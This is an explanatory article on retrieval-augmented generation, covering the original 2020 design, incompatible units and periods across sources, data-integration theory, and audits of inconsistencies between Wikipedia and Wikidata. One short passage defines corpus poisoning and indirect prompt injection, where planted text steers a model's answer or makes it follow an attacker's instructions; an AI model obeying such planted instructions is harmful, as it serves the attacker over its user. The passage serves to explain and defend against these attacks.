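# Retrieval-augmented generation: incompatible sources and malicious content

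## How retrieval supplies a language model with outside knowledge

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method in which software fetches material relevant to a question and gives it to a language model to answer from. The material may come from a company's files, an encyclopedia, a database or the open web, and the whole collection is usually called the corpus. The aim is grounding, which means tying an answer to outside material that a reader can identify. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes RAG as having become the default way to adapt a model to knowledge it did not get from training.

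### What training leaves out

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts text well. The parameters stay fixed after training. The model's parametric memory, which is what it can produce from these parameters alone, has gaps.

Some of the gaps in a model's knowledge arise because its training data ends at a cutoff date, and that cutoff is less clean than developers' statements suggest. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about events that nobody could have predicted before the news reported them, then looked for the dates at which answers suddenly got worse. On a scale from 0 to 2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards, although Anthropic declares a single cutoff of January 2025. Part of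 the earlier drop may reflect caution, since the model also declined more questions about the middle period. A model's answer about its own cutoff can also be wrong. xAI's Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, a year earlier than the date indicated by both the test and xAI's documentation.

A model can also fail to mention a change that its training data covers. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, includes questions about changes that the tested models had demonstrably learned. When the prompt contained no date, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer in 89 to 100% of cases.

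Private data, such as a client's files or a firm's product catalogue, was never in the model's training text. A developer can train the model further on this data, but as Tang and colleagues point out, this requires access to the parameters, which developers don't have with closed models. Further training also costs more as the data grows, and it can weaken the model's existing abilities.

Models also struggle with rare facts, which make up most of the knowledge in web-scale text, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026). Researchers long assumed that models failed on these facts because they had never stored them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models store many of them but cannot always recall them. The study took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model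 could supply it given the text that originally preceded it, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 26 to 34% directly, and 11 to 12% even when they generated intermediate reasoning first. Rarity mostly affected recall. Gemini-3-Pro directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% from the least visited. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia is a favourable test, and models could well do worse on more obscure material. Rare facts with more than one documented account are harder still. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the best open-weight model with over a trillion parameters recalled every account of such a fact only 52.38% of the time.

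Retrieval helps in all these cases because the model can read the fact instead of recalling it. In an early test, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) added one retrieved paragraph to each question in PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, and this significantly improved the accuracy of smaller models.

### One question through the pipeline

One question Lewis and colleagues used was "Who is the President of Peru?" Suppose a user asks it in December 2018, nine months after Pedro Pablo Kuczynski resigned and his vice-president, Martín Vizcarra, took office. The corpus is Wikipedia as it stood that month.

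Before a user asks a question, software splits each document into passages that the system will index, retrieve and show to the model. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia's articles into 21 million blocks of 100 words each. Splitting at a fixed length is quick but crude, because a cut can separate "he took office in March 2018" from the sentence that names him. Tang and colleagues describe two kinds of remedy. Adaptive methods place the cuts according to content, for instance by using a language model to find where the topic shifts. In "late chunking", a model processes the entire document before the software divides it, so that each passage keeps some of its context.

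Next, a smaller model called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Similar texts have embeddings that are close together. The system stores the embeddings in an index, which lets it find passages close to the question without comparing the question with all 21 million passages.

When the question comes in, the retriever, the component that ranks passages by relevance, embeds it too. It scores each candidate passage by the inner product of the two embeddings, which is calculated by multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results. The retriever then passes on the *k* highest-scoring passages; *k* was often 5 or 10 in the 2020 experiments. This method is called dense retrieval. The older method, sparse retrieval, scores passages by the words they share with the question. Its standard algorithm, BM25, remains hard to beat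 for names, identifiers and code. Dense retrieval can connect "president" with "head of state", which BM25 cannot, so many systems run both and merge the rankings. A slower model, the reranker, may then reorder the shortlist.

These methods measure relevance. A passage from 2016 on Kuczynski's election victory is highly relevant to the question, but an inner product does not measure whether the passage is out of date or false.

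The system then builds the prompt, usually by joining the question, the retrieved passages and the developer's instructions, such as to answer only from the passages and to cite them, into one text. Models use long inputs unevenly, so more passages are not always better, and some systems trim or summarise what the retriever returned. The model receives the combined text as a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) and generates the answer one token at a time.

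A language model normally writes citations as part of its answer. The developer labels each passage, the model writes a label beside a claim, and the interface turns the label into a link. Because the model generates the label like the rest of the answer, the link shows which passage the model cited but not whether that passage supports the claim. A human reader or a second model has to check that.

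### The formula of 2020

Current systems leave it to the language model to weigh the passages against each other. The original design did so in the open, with a formula that still gives the clearest view of how retrieval controls an answer. Write *x* for the question, *z* for a passage and *y* for an answer. Lewis and colleagues define the probability of the answer as

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

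The retrieval probability $p_\eta(z \mid x)$ is the weight the retriever gives passage *z* for question *x*, and $p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that the generator, the model writing the answer, assigns to answer *y* when it sees the question with that passage alone. The system multiplies the two for each of the top *k* passages and adds the products. The retrieval probability is proportional to the exponential of the inner product, so modest differences in the inner product become large differences in weight.

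Take two passages and some invented numbers. Passage A reports Vizcarra's swearing-in in March 2018. Passage B reports Kuczynski's election in 2016. If A's score exceeds B's by 0.85, their retrieval probabilities come to about 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose that the generator, shown A, gives "Vizcarra" a probability of 0.9 and "Kuczynski" 0.05, and that shown B it gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Then:

- Vizcarra: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66
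- Kuczynski: 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.275

The remaining 0.065 goes to other answers, and the system answers "Vizcarra". If the retrieval weights are swapped, so that B gets 0.7 and A gets 0.3, the generator's probabilities for each passage stay the same, but the combined probabilities change. Vizcarra falls to 0.34, Kuczynski rises to 0.575, and the system answers "Kuczynski", who left office in March.

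This version, which Lewis and colleagues call RAG-Sequence, assumes a single passage accounts for the entire answer. Their other version, RAG-Token, recalculates the weighted sum for each token, so one sentence can draw on several passages.

The 2020 system used BART-large, a model with 400 million parameters, as its generator. Training adjusted the generator and the question encoder together, without labels showing which passage to retrieve. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions that people had typed into Google, the system gave exactly the expected answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for T5, a model with 11 billion parameters that answered without retrieval. Developers today more often take a trained language model, leave its parameters unchanged and put the retrieved passages in the prompt. The retrieval score then mostly determines which passages are included and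 in what order. How much each passage influences the answer depends on how the model processes the prompt, and no explicit formula shows it.

### Swapping the index

Lewis and colleagues also ran a small test of how far an answer depends on the corpus. They listed 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, built one index from Wikipedia as of each date, and asked the same model "Who is {position}?" with each index.

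| Index | Correct for the leaders of 2016 | Correct for the leaders of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| Wikipedia, December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Replacing the index updated the answers without retraining, as Lewis and colleagues wanted to demonstrate. The low figures in the table matter just as much, because they show that the model almost never answered correctly from its own memory when the index came from the wrong year. The researchers report only accuracy, but a natural inference is that the system mostly named the other year's leaders. The 12% may be higher than the 4% because a 2018 encyclopedia still mentions the leaders of 2016, while a 2016 encyclopedia can hardly name their successors.

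The test is narrow, with 82 questions, one sentence pattern and a model that is tiny by current standards. A larger model has far more knowledge in its parameters that could compete with a retrieved passage, so the figures should not be applied to today's systems. But the test does show that a retrieval system can follow its index closely even when the index is wrong for the question. Lewis and colleagues list being "human-writable" as an advantage of such a memory. They had the system's operator in mind, but anyone who can edit the documents can change what the system answers.

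### Web search, databases, graphs and agents

Retrieval now takes several forms, and they differ in who or what selects the material.

In web search, the model or the software around it sends a query to a search engine and reads the pages that come back. The corpus is then the public web, which no operator controls and anyone can add to.

To retrieve information from a database, the model writes a query in a formal language, usually SQL. The database runs the query without computing similarity scores, and the model phrases the resulting rows as an answer. The query has to name the right tables and columns, so the model needs the schema, which declares the source's fields, types, units, identifiers and relations. If the query names the wrong column, the database still returns a precise value, with no sign of the mistake.

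Graph retrieval uses entities joined by named relations. The graph may already exist, as with Wikidata, the public knowledge graph maintained alongside Wikipedia, or a language model may extract it from documents. Tang and colleagues describe two influential systems that use extracted graphs. HippoRAG finds the question's entities in its graph and spreads outward to their neighbours, so a search for Peru's president can reach facts in documents that contain none of the question's words. Microsoft's GraphRAG groups related entities into communities and writes a summary of each. When it answers from these summaries, the generator receives a model's account of the sources instead of their original text.

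The largest change is that the language model can now control retrieval. Early pipelines typically retrieved once per question (*ITER*, 2026), whereas a search agent, a language model that decides its own next step, can retrieve, examine the results and search again. Tang and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the model makes that decision, so a system that loops three times because its designer fixed that number is still a pipeline. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) describes "deep research" systems that repeat this cycle over long stretches and write a report at the end. The newer methods have not replaced older retrieval methods. Agents tend to write keyword queries, and the same paper cites a study of scientific search in which this made word-matching retrievers competitive with dense ones.

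*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) explains that the extra steps are needed because complex questions often require evidence from several sources, which a single retrieval cannot deliver. To answer "Which party did the Peruvian president's predecessor belong to?", for example, the system must first identify Vizcarra as president, then Kuczynski as his predecessor, and then Kuczynski's party. If the first search returns only the 2016 passage, the agent may take Kuczynski for the sitting president, look up his predecessor, Ollanta Humala, and report Humala's party with a citation for every step. Unlike a single-pass system, an agent can also notice the dates and search again, but whether it does depends on when it judges that it has enough evidence. Tang and colleagues, discussing systems that let a model decide whether to search at all, note that models are poor judges of the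 limits of their own knowledge.

Some agents track provenance, the record of where a passage came from, who wrote it and when it changed. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of PaperQA2, which answers scientific questions from the full text of papers and preserves the citations. Such a record lets a reader go back to the source, though the source may still be wrong.

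### Three properties of a grounded answer

People call an answer "grounded" when it comes with a source, and the word then tends to cover three different properties.

A user who relies on the answer needs it to match the retrieved passage, the passage to be true, and the system to have read the passage's terms, units, dates and categories as the source meant them. Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

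Suppose a user asks who was president of Peru, meaning the head of state, in December 2018. The correct answer is Martín Vizcarra. The system might retrieve a table of officials that lists César Villanueva under "president", because Peru's constitution gives the prime minister the title of president of the Council of Ministers. The table is correct by its own definition and the system repeats it exactly, but the answer is wrong. The system might instead retrieve a Wikipedia passage in which a vandal has replaced Vizcarra's name with another, and repeat the false name faithfully. Or it might retrieve the genuine passage on Vizcarra and still answer "Kuczynski" from parametric memory. Comparing the answer with its citation would reveal the error only in this last case.

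Lewis and colleagues' wording shows how easily grounding in a source can be confused with factual accuracy. They describe their system as "more strongly grounded in real factual knowledge (in this case Wikipedia)", but concede in the next paragraph that Wikipedia, like any other external source, will probably never be entirely factual. An answer can also be correct without support from a source. On Natural Questions, their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

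Tests differ in which property they can detect. A common experiment gives the model a passage with a deliberately false detail and checks whether the answer repeats it. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) does this with ATLAS, an earlier retrieval model. If a counterfactual passage names Milan and the model answers "Milan", the model is relying on the passage. This measures whether the answer matches the passage, so a model succeeds by repeating something untrue. Scoring only the final answer against a key catches errors of every kind but cannot distinguish between them. As Tang and colleagues observe, it also cannot show whether the system never found the evidence or found it but did not use it.

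### The assumption behind retrieval

A system that retrieves passages by relevance and answers from them relies on the passages being honest and comparable. Passages are honest if nobody wrote or altered them to steer the answer. Honest passages can still contain mistakes, which have always been a risk of retrieval, but ordinary mistakes aren't tailored to a particular question or to the retriever. Passages are comparable if they and the question use terms, fields, units and identifiers in the same sense, or if the system can translate between the different uses. Both assumptions are fairly safe within a single encyclopedia edited to common conventions, but less safe when one answer draws on company tables, a public knowledge graph and a dozen web pages.

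When sources aren't comparable, two accurate ones can appear to contradict each other, or appear to agree even though they count different things. For the model, the apparent contradiction is a knowledge conflict, a disagreement between retrieved passages or between a passage and the model's parametric memory. Conflicts can also have innocent causes, such as the different dates of the Peruvian passages, but the model has access only to the disagreement and not to its cause.

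Attackers can deliberately exploit retrieval. In corpus poisoning, an attacker plants or alters content so that a system retrieves it and changes its answer. The text must both rank highly and influence the model's answer. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a model will read, so that the model follows them as if the user had given them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 135 studies of such attacks and of defences against them, stresses that an attacker needs only some influence over what the system reads, and no access to the model or the prompt that the user sees.

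## How sources can describe the same fact in incompatible ways

Database researchers have worked since the early 1980s on combining separately designed databases. They found that two accurate databases can disagree because their designers recorded the same thing differently. Kim and Seo (1991), in *Classifying Schematic and Data Heterogeneity in Multidatabase Systems*, distinguished schematic differences in how databases arrange their data from differences in the data itself. A retrieval system that reads a company table, a news article and a knowledge graph can encounter both.

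### One firm's revenue in three sources

Suppose a user asks for the 2024 revenue of Larkfield, a fictional American pump maker, and the system retrieves three records.

| Source | Figure for 2024 | Unit | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet table | 412,000 | thousands of US dollars | July 2023 to June 2024 |
| News article | $438 million | US dollars | January to December 2024 |
| Knowledge graph | 405.6 million | euros | January to December 2024 |

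All three figures are true. At an assumed rate of 1.08 dollars to the euro, the graph's figure converts to $438.0 million, the same as the article's. The table's figure is lower because it covers a different twelve months. If Larkfield took in $200 million in the second half of 2023, $212 million in the first half of 2024 and $226 million in the second half, its total is $412 million for the year to June 2024 and $438 million for calendar year 2024.

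The article and the graph record the same fact, and the table records a different one, but a reader without the last two columns might conclude otherwise. The values 412,000 and $438 million differ by a factor of more than a thousand. If the reader guesses that the table is in thousands and assumes dollars throughout, the figures become $412 million in the table, $438 million in the article and $405.6 million in the graph. The table and the graph then seem to agree to within 2%, and the article looks like the outlier. A system that followed the majority would answer "about $410 million" for the calendar year, which is wrong even though both sources it cited are accurate.

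### Kinds of mismatch

Software has to establish that two records describe the same thing before comparing them, and sources often use different identifiers for the same thing. MIT's *Semantic Integration (COIN Project)* (2002), a set of lecture slides, shows how three financial data services, all owned by Primark, listed the carmaker Daimler-Benz. Disclosure used "DAIMLER BENZ CORP", Worldscope "DAIMLER-BENZ AG" and Datastream "DAIMLER-BENZ". A program that joins records on exact names would treat these as three firms. A program can also wrongly merge records of different things that share a name. Suchanek and Luu note in *Knowledge Bases and Language Models* (2023) that a request for the books of John Smith could refer to any of hundreds of authors.

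The three services also used different units. Disclosure reported Daimler-Benz's sales as 97,737,000,000 in German marks, Worldscope as 56,268,168 in thousands of dollars, and Datastream as 97,736,992 in thousands of marks. At the slides' rate of 0.58 dollars to the mark, 97.7 billion marks is about $56.7 billion. This is within 1% of Worldscope's figure, and rounding in the rate can explain the difference.

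Unit errors are easy to miss because the software still returns a result. *Context Interchange* (Goh, Bressan and colleagues, 1997) gives the example of a user who asks two databases which companies have revenue above their expenses. One database lists the Japanese company NTT's revenue as 1,000,000, in thousands of yen, and the other lists its expenses as 5,000,000, in dollars. Comparing the figures directly returns no companies. But at 0.0096 dollars to the yen, NTT's revenue is $9.6 million, so it should be in the answer.

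Definitions can differ even when the name, unit and date all match. The MIT slides list Exxon's net sales for the year to 31 December 1995 as $121.8 billion in Disclosure and $107.9 billion in Worldscope, and give no reason for the difference. One likely cause is that only one service included excise taxes on fuel. That would explain why Mobil, another oil company, shows a similar gap of 11 to 12%, while General Electric's two figures are almost identical.

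Sources also differ in granularity, or how finely they divide a quantity. Larkfield's half-year figures are enough to calculate either annual total, but the two totals aren't enough to recover the half-year figures. The totals show only that Larkfield brought in $26 million more in the second half of 2024 than in the second half of 2023.

Many facts hold only for a certain period, such as who is president of Peru. The meaning of a column can also change over time. A German firm might have kept its accounts in marks until the end of 1998 and in euros from January 1999. Unless the column records the change, the firm's sales appear to halve overnight, because one euro replaced 1.96 marks.

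A missing value may mean "no" or "unknown", and the graph looks the same either way. Suppose the graph lists Larkfield subsidiaries in Canada and Poland but none in Mexico. Larkfield has no Mexican subsidiary if the list is complete, but it may have one if the editors added only the subsidiaries they knew about.

The user's question can also fail to fit the sources. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *The Knowledge Alignment Problem*, give the example "What is the 15th most populous city in the United States?", where the answer depends on the year. A user may also set a condition that the database doesn't record, such as a writer's nationality. The question about Larkfield doesn't specify which twelve months count as 2024, so both $412 million and $438 million are correct. Zhang and colleagues built a system that asks the user to clarify in such cases.

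### Mappings and certain answers

The standard remedy in database research is to choose a common schema and record how each source relates to it. In *A survey of approaches to automatic schema matching*, Rahm and Bernstein (2001) use "matching" to mean the search for corresponding elements. In their example, one customer database has columns named C#, FirstName and LastName, and another has CustID and Contact. A match pairs C# with CustID, and FirstName and LastName with Contact. A mapping expression then specifies the conversion, for instance that Contact is FirstName joined to LastName.

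Matching software can compare column names, data types and sample values, but the algorithms that Rahm and Bernstein concentrate on return pairs of matching elements without expressions for how the elements are related. Such an algorithm could pair the revenue column in Larkfield's table with the revenue relation in the graph without indicating that one is in thousands of dollars and the other in euros.

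Lenzerini's *Data Integration* (2002) gives the formal account. A data integration system consists of a global schema $\mathcal{G}$, which is the common one, a source schema $\mathcal{S}$ and a mapping $\mathcal{M}$ between them. For Larkfield, the global schema might have one relation, revenue, with four fields: the firm, the first day of the period, the last day, and the amount in millions of dollars. The mapping would then contain three rules for a value *v* labelled with the year *y*:

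- In the table, *v* covers 1 July of the previous year to 30 June of *y*, and the amount is *v* ÷ 1,000.
- In the article, *v* million dollars covers the calendar year *y*, and the amount is *v*.
- In the graph, *v* million euros covers the calendar year *y*, and the amount is *v* × 1.08, rounded to the nearest million.

A query for calendar 2024 now returns 438, which both the article and the graph support, and a query for the year to June 2024 returns 412.

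Designers can write such rules in two ways. In the global-as-view approach, they define each element of the global schema as a query over the sources. This generally makes questions easier to answer, but they may have to revise existing definitions when they add a source. In the local-as-view approach, they describe each source in terms of the global schema. They can then add a source by writing only a new description, but the system has to work out how to combine the descriptions for each question.

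Sources and mappings rarely settle everything, so several different global databases may be compatible with them. Lenzerini calls a global database *B* legal if it obeys the rules of the global schema and satisfies the mapping for the source data *D*. The certain answers to a query *q* are the ones that hold in every legal database:

$$\text{certain}(q, D) = \{\, t : t \in q^{B} \text{ for every legal } B \,\}$$

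Here *t* is a candidate answer and $q^{B}$ is the set of answers that *q* returns from *B*. A possible answer needs to hold in only one legal database.

Suppose the system has only Larkfield's table and nobody recorded when the firm's financial year ends. Then the mapping can specify only that Larkfield had revenue of $412 million in some twelve-month period ending in 2024. In some legal databases that period is the calendar year, and in others it is the year to June. So $412 million is a possible but not certain answer to "What was revenue in calendar 2024?", while "yes" is a certain answer to "Did Larkfield have revenue of $412 million in some twelve-month period ending in 2024?"

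The same method handles missing values, as long as the mapping specifies how complete each source is. In Lenzerini's example, a list of women who belong to a couple contains only Ann, and a list of men who do contains only Bill. If the lists are sound, meaning that everyone on them belongs there but others may be missing, Ann and Bill may each have a partner who isn't listed, so a query for all couples has no certain answer. If the lists are exact, with nobody missing, Ann and Bill must be the only couple. With local-as-view descriptions, finding the certain answers to simple queries takes polynomial time, which is manageable, if the sources are sound. If they are exact, however, the problem is coNP-complete, and no known method solves every case efficiently.

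Some combinations of sources have no legal database. Without the rounding in the third Larkfield rule, the graph would give 438.048 where the article gives 438. If the global schema allows only one amount per firm and period, no database can satisfy both sources, and Lenzerini notes that query answering then becomes meaningless. He outlines a repair that keeps the schema's rules strict and satisfies the mapping as closely as possible. In practice, he adds, people usually clean the data before combining it.

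A certain answer can also be false, because soundness is an assumption about the sources and a planted record violates it. If Larkfield's table were the only source and someone changed 412,000 to 512,000 in it, the mapping would convert the false figure correctly, and $512 million would become a certain answer for the year to June.

### What splitting and conversion remove

Mapping values between sources requires the unit, period and definition behind each one. A RAG pipeline often drops these details before the text reaches the model. Larkfield's spreadsheet might have "USD thousands, years ended 30 June" at the top and the revenue row forty lines below. If the software splits the text between them, it indexes the revenue row as just "Revenue 2024 412,000".

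*Beyond Top-K* (2026) measured this loss in financial documents that use the Indian units lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million), where confusing the two changes a figure by a factor of 100. With fixed-length splitting at the shortest length tested, 67.4% of passages containing at least one table row of figures had no line stating a unit, and 73.8% had no fiscal-year header. In passages five times as long, these shares were 5.4% and 40.5%. A splitter that carried the unit and year rows over into each new passage reduced the share without a unit to 14.7% at the shortest length and to 1% or less at the others, but 27 to 30% of passages still had no year, whatever their length.

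*Q&A on Any Spreadsheet Requires Interpreting Its Grid Structure* (2026) found that practitioners reported loss of context during splitting in 59% of the threads it analysed, more than any other failure. People tend to post when something has gone wrong, so this figure shows how common the complaint is relative to others, not how often splitting loses context.

Converting a document to text can do similar damage before the text is split. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Markdown Conversion of Financial Tables* (2025), on Malaysian company reports, includes a failed conversion that lost the entire column for 2023. *TEN* (2025), on rebuilding tables from text, describes outputs with values under the wrong headers, which turned correct numbers into false statements. One of its tables has "(in thousands)" in a separate row above the figures, so a split just below that row would separate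 the unit from the figures. Converting a knowledge graph to text can also lose information. If the software prints only the firm, relation and value from the Larkfield graph, the model receives "Larkfield, revenue, 405600000", without the currency or year.

The passage "Revenue 2024 412,000" omits the currency, scale and reporting period, and embedding similarity cannot restore them. The passage can still rank high for a question about the firm's revenue, while the line that gives those details, "USD thousands, years ended 30 June", may rank too low to reach the model because it contains neither the firm's name nor the word "revenue". Late chunking lets an embedding reflect the surrounding document, which could improve the ranking, but the model that writes the answer still receives the passage without its surrounding text.

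Embeddings also represent numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on a retrieval task that depended on numerical details, and they averaged 54% accuracy where guessing would give 50%. They did best on decimals such as 0.5, at 62%, and no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers. They also treated 8% and 0.08 differently. Newer encoders may do better, but they still couldn't tell whether a figure is in dollars or thousands of dollars if the passage doesn't say.

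### Whether a capable model still needs a schema

Much of this theory dates from before software could read ordinary prose, and one could argue that a capable model makes explicit schemas unnecessary. When a passage omits the unit, such a model can infer that a figure of 412,000 is in thousands of dollars, because companies often report that way and a manufacturer with 1,800 employees cannot survive on $412,000 a year. If another passage mentions "a record $412 million in the year to June", the model can combine the two without anyone having written a mapping. A search agent may also be able to open the original spreadsheet and find the unit in the header.

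A model cannot recover information that is missing from everything it can reach. For example, one firm's financial year may end in June and another's in December, but splitting the documents may reduce both tables to "Revenue 2024 412,000". If nothing else distinguishes the firms, the model has the same input for both and no basis for answering differently. A more capable model may make a better guess by using the more common year-end in the industry. But if seven in ten such firms close their books in December, a model that always answers December will be wrong about the other three. The source supports only the answer that the figure covers a year ending in 2024 and that the exact months are unknown.

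Rahm and Bernstein similarly held that no program can find all matches between two schemas fully automatically, mainly because most schemas depend on some meaning that their designers never formally expressed and often never documented. They therefore wanted software to propose matches and a person to accept or correct them. Language models can propose much better matches than the software of 2001, but they can't access undocumented meaning either.

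An explicit schema also seems to help when the information hasn't been lost. In *Executable Schema Contracts* (Jonnalagedda, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an agent that used a schema scored 10.2 points higher than plain retrieval on BlendQA, a set of questions that draw on Wikidata and text. Generic agents with the same language model gained only 1.0 to 1.3 points. The system drafted the schema from the data with a language model's help, so the result supports making the structure explicit but doesn't show that people have to write it.

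Lenzerini's definitions determine which answers follow from given sources and a given mapping, but they cannot be used to estimate how many real sources use conflicting units or year-ends, or how often a system retrieves two such sources together. The available counts measure something narrower. *Beyond Top-K* counted passages without a unit, but a model may still answer correctly from some of those. Zhang and colleagues found a mismatch between question and table in about 80% of their examples, but they had first used GPT-4 to remove conditions from the questions. Estimating a realistic rate of such conflicts requires comparing what existing sources record about the same facts.

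## Audits of disagreement between text, tables and knowledge graphs

To estimate how often real sources conflict, researchers have to compare the same fact in two of them. Wikipedia and Wikidata are convenient for this because both are public and cover many of the same facts, but volunteers edit them under different schemas and at different times. In *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026) built Kontrast, which answers the same question from each source and compares the answers.

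### Wikipedia's tables against Wikidata

Wei and colleagues collected 2,870 questions from existing benchmarks, all answerable from Wikipedia's tables, its infoboxes (the summary boxes beside articles) or related text. About half are simple, such as "Who was the king of England in 1756?", and the rest need several steps or arithmetic. The researchers treated the benchmarks' answer to each question as Wikipedia's answer.

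To get Wikidata's answer, they gave only the question to GRASP, a program in which a language model explores the graph and then writes a query in SPARQL, a query language for graphs. They ran the query on a copy of Wikidata dated 10 May 2025. They then compared the two answers, using simple rules to label the clear cases and a language model to label the rest.

Wei and colleagues repeated this with three sizes of the Qwen3 language model writing the queries. The largest, with 235 billion parameters, gave these results for the cases in which Wikidata returned a value:

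| Label | Answer from Wikipedia | Answer from Wikidata | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | George II | George II of Great Britain | 38.6% |
| More detail in Wikidata | *Chariots of Fire* came out in 1981 | Six release dates from March 1981 to May 1982 | 11.3% |
| More detail in the table | Johnny Depp, Keira Knightley and others starred in *Pirates of the Caribbean* | Johnny Depp | 9.4% |
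| Temporal change | The finale of *Designated Survivor* was on 16 May 2018 | 7 June 2019 | 2.0% |
| Different answer | Dakar's elevation is 22 m | 10 m | 38.7% |

The two sources agree about *Chariots of Fire*. The question called for a year, and Wikidata lists a separate release date for each country. The two dates for *Designated Survivor* were each correct at some point. The earlier answer dates from when the second season looked like the last, but the series then ran for a third.

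Wei and colleagues use Dakar's elevation as their example of a direct conflict, but they add that the two figures may come from different places in the city. If so, both are correct, like Larkfield's two revenue totals.

Wei and colleagues also describe three kinds of gap in Wikidata. A link can be missing. Wikidata has entries for the television series *Decoupled* and for its director, Hardik Mehta, but nothing connects them. An entity can be missing, such as Angie Barker, whom Wikipedia lists in a sports hall of fame. The schema can also lack a field needed to answer a question. Wikidata can record that a runner reached a semi-final, but not which one. When asked who ran fastest in the first semi-final of the men's 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics, the query returned Usain Bolt with 9.87 seconds, while the Wikipedia answer is Justin Gatlin with 9.82. Wei and colleagues found these gaps by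 reading the pages themselves. Their software can't detect them reliably, so the table has no row for them.

### Why 61.4% is not a rate of contradiction

According to the table, 61.4% of the cases did not fully match. This includes 22.7% where the answers differed only in detail or date, and 38.7% listed under "different answer". The second group contains real contradictions, but also mismatches caused by errors in the queries and gaps in Wikidata's schema.

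For the most passing yards in a single American football game, the Wikipedia answer is 554 yards, while the Wikidata query returned Norm Van Brocklin, the player who threw them. The two sources don't conflict. The query returned the record holder because Wikidata doesn't store the record itself in the form the question needs. The Olympic question fails similarly, because its query returns the nearest thing the schema can express.

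The results for the smaller models also suggest that query errors contribute to the mismatches. The mismatch rate was 68.4% with the smallest model (4 billion parameters) and 61.4% with the largest. Wikipedia and Wikidata were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from the queries. Part of it may arise because each model's queries returned values for a different set of questions.

The largest model wrote an executable query for 79.5% of the 2,870 questions, and 63.7% of those queries returned results. After Wei and colleagues removed duplicates and very long results, roughly 1,340 cases remained, fewer than half of the questions. Some of the excluded questions might have revealed further gaps. When the researchers inspected 15 failed queries, they found missing entities but also server timeouts, malformed queries and questions that nobody could answer without context, such as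 "Who is their current manufacturer of their uniform kits?"

Some mismatches arise because the Wikipedia answers are as old as the benchmarks that supplied them, while the copy of Wikidata is from 2025. The language model that assigned the labels received only the question and the two answers. It could label two finale dates as a change over time, but it would probably label two population figures without years as a plain conflict. The true share of temporal differences may therefore be higher than 2.0%.

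Wei and colleagues had one annotator check 80 labels, 30 assigned by the rules and 50 by the language model, and the annotator agreed with all of them. The sample wasn't random, and the annotator judged only whether each label described the relation between the two answers. For example, "different answer" is a correct label for "554 yards" and "Norm Van Brocklin". The check is therefore evidence that the labels were assigned correctly, but it doesn't measure how many of the differences come from the sources.

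*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) reports a manual check of 100 Wikidata facts against the Wikipedia sentences meant to support them, which found eight mismatches. Its example is a sentence that calls Rakel Dink the head of the Hrant Dink Foundation, while Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as her spouse. The sentence omits the marriage but doesn't contradict it.

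### Contradictions inside Wikipedia

*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) looks for contradictions within Wikipedia, starting from its prose. The researchers began with the warning tags that editors place on articles they consider inconsistent. About 1,200 articles carried such tags in February 2024. They checked 261 tags and judged 130 valid. They used these to write 253 test questions, each with two passages that lead to different answers.

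Some of the contradictions are obvious. For example, one passage states that three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, and another states that two do. In 36% of the questions, the reader has to infer the contradiction. For example, one passage gives the number of people who survived the sinking of the *Lusitania*, while the other says only that 1,195 of the 1,959 people on board died, which implies a different number of survivors (764). Software that looks for two different values in the same field would miss this contradiction.

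Tags cannot be used to estimate how often inconsistencies occur, because editors tag only those they notice. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) has the same limitation, since its 384 inconsistencies from 353 machine-learning papers were found with the help of the papers' peer reviews.

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, randomly sampled 700 single facts from the English Wikipedia of 1 November 2024. They gave each fact to CLAIRE, a search agent that looks through the rest of the encyclopedia, including tables and infoboxes, for contradictions. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts as contradicted, and people confirmed 23 of the contradictions.

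That is 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. Semnani and colleagues describe the result as "at least 3.3%" because CLAIRE may have overlooked contradictions. But sampling error could also have inflated the figure, so a safer lower bound is 1.6%. Even that would be about 38 million facts across the encyclopedia.

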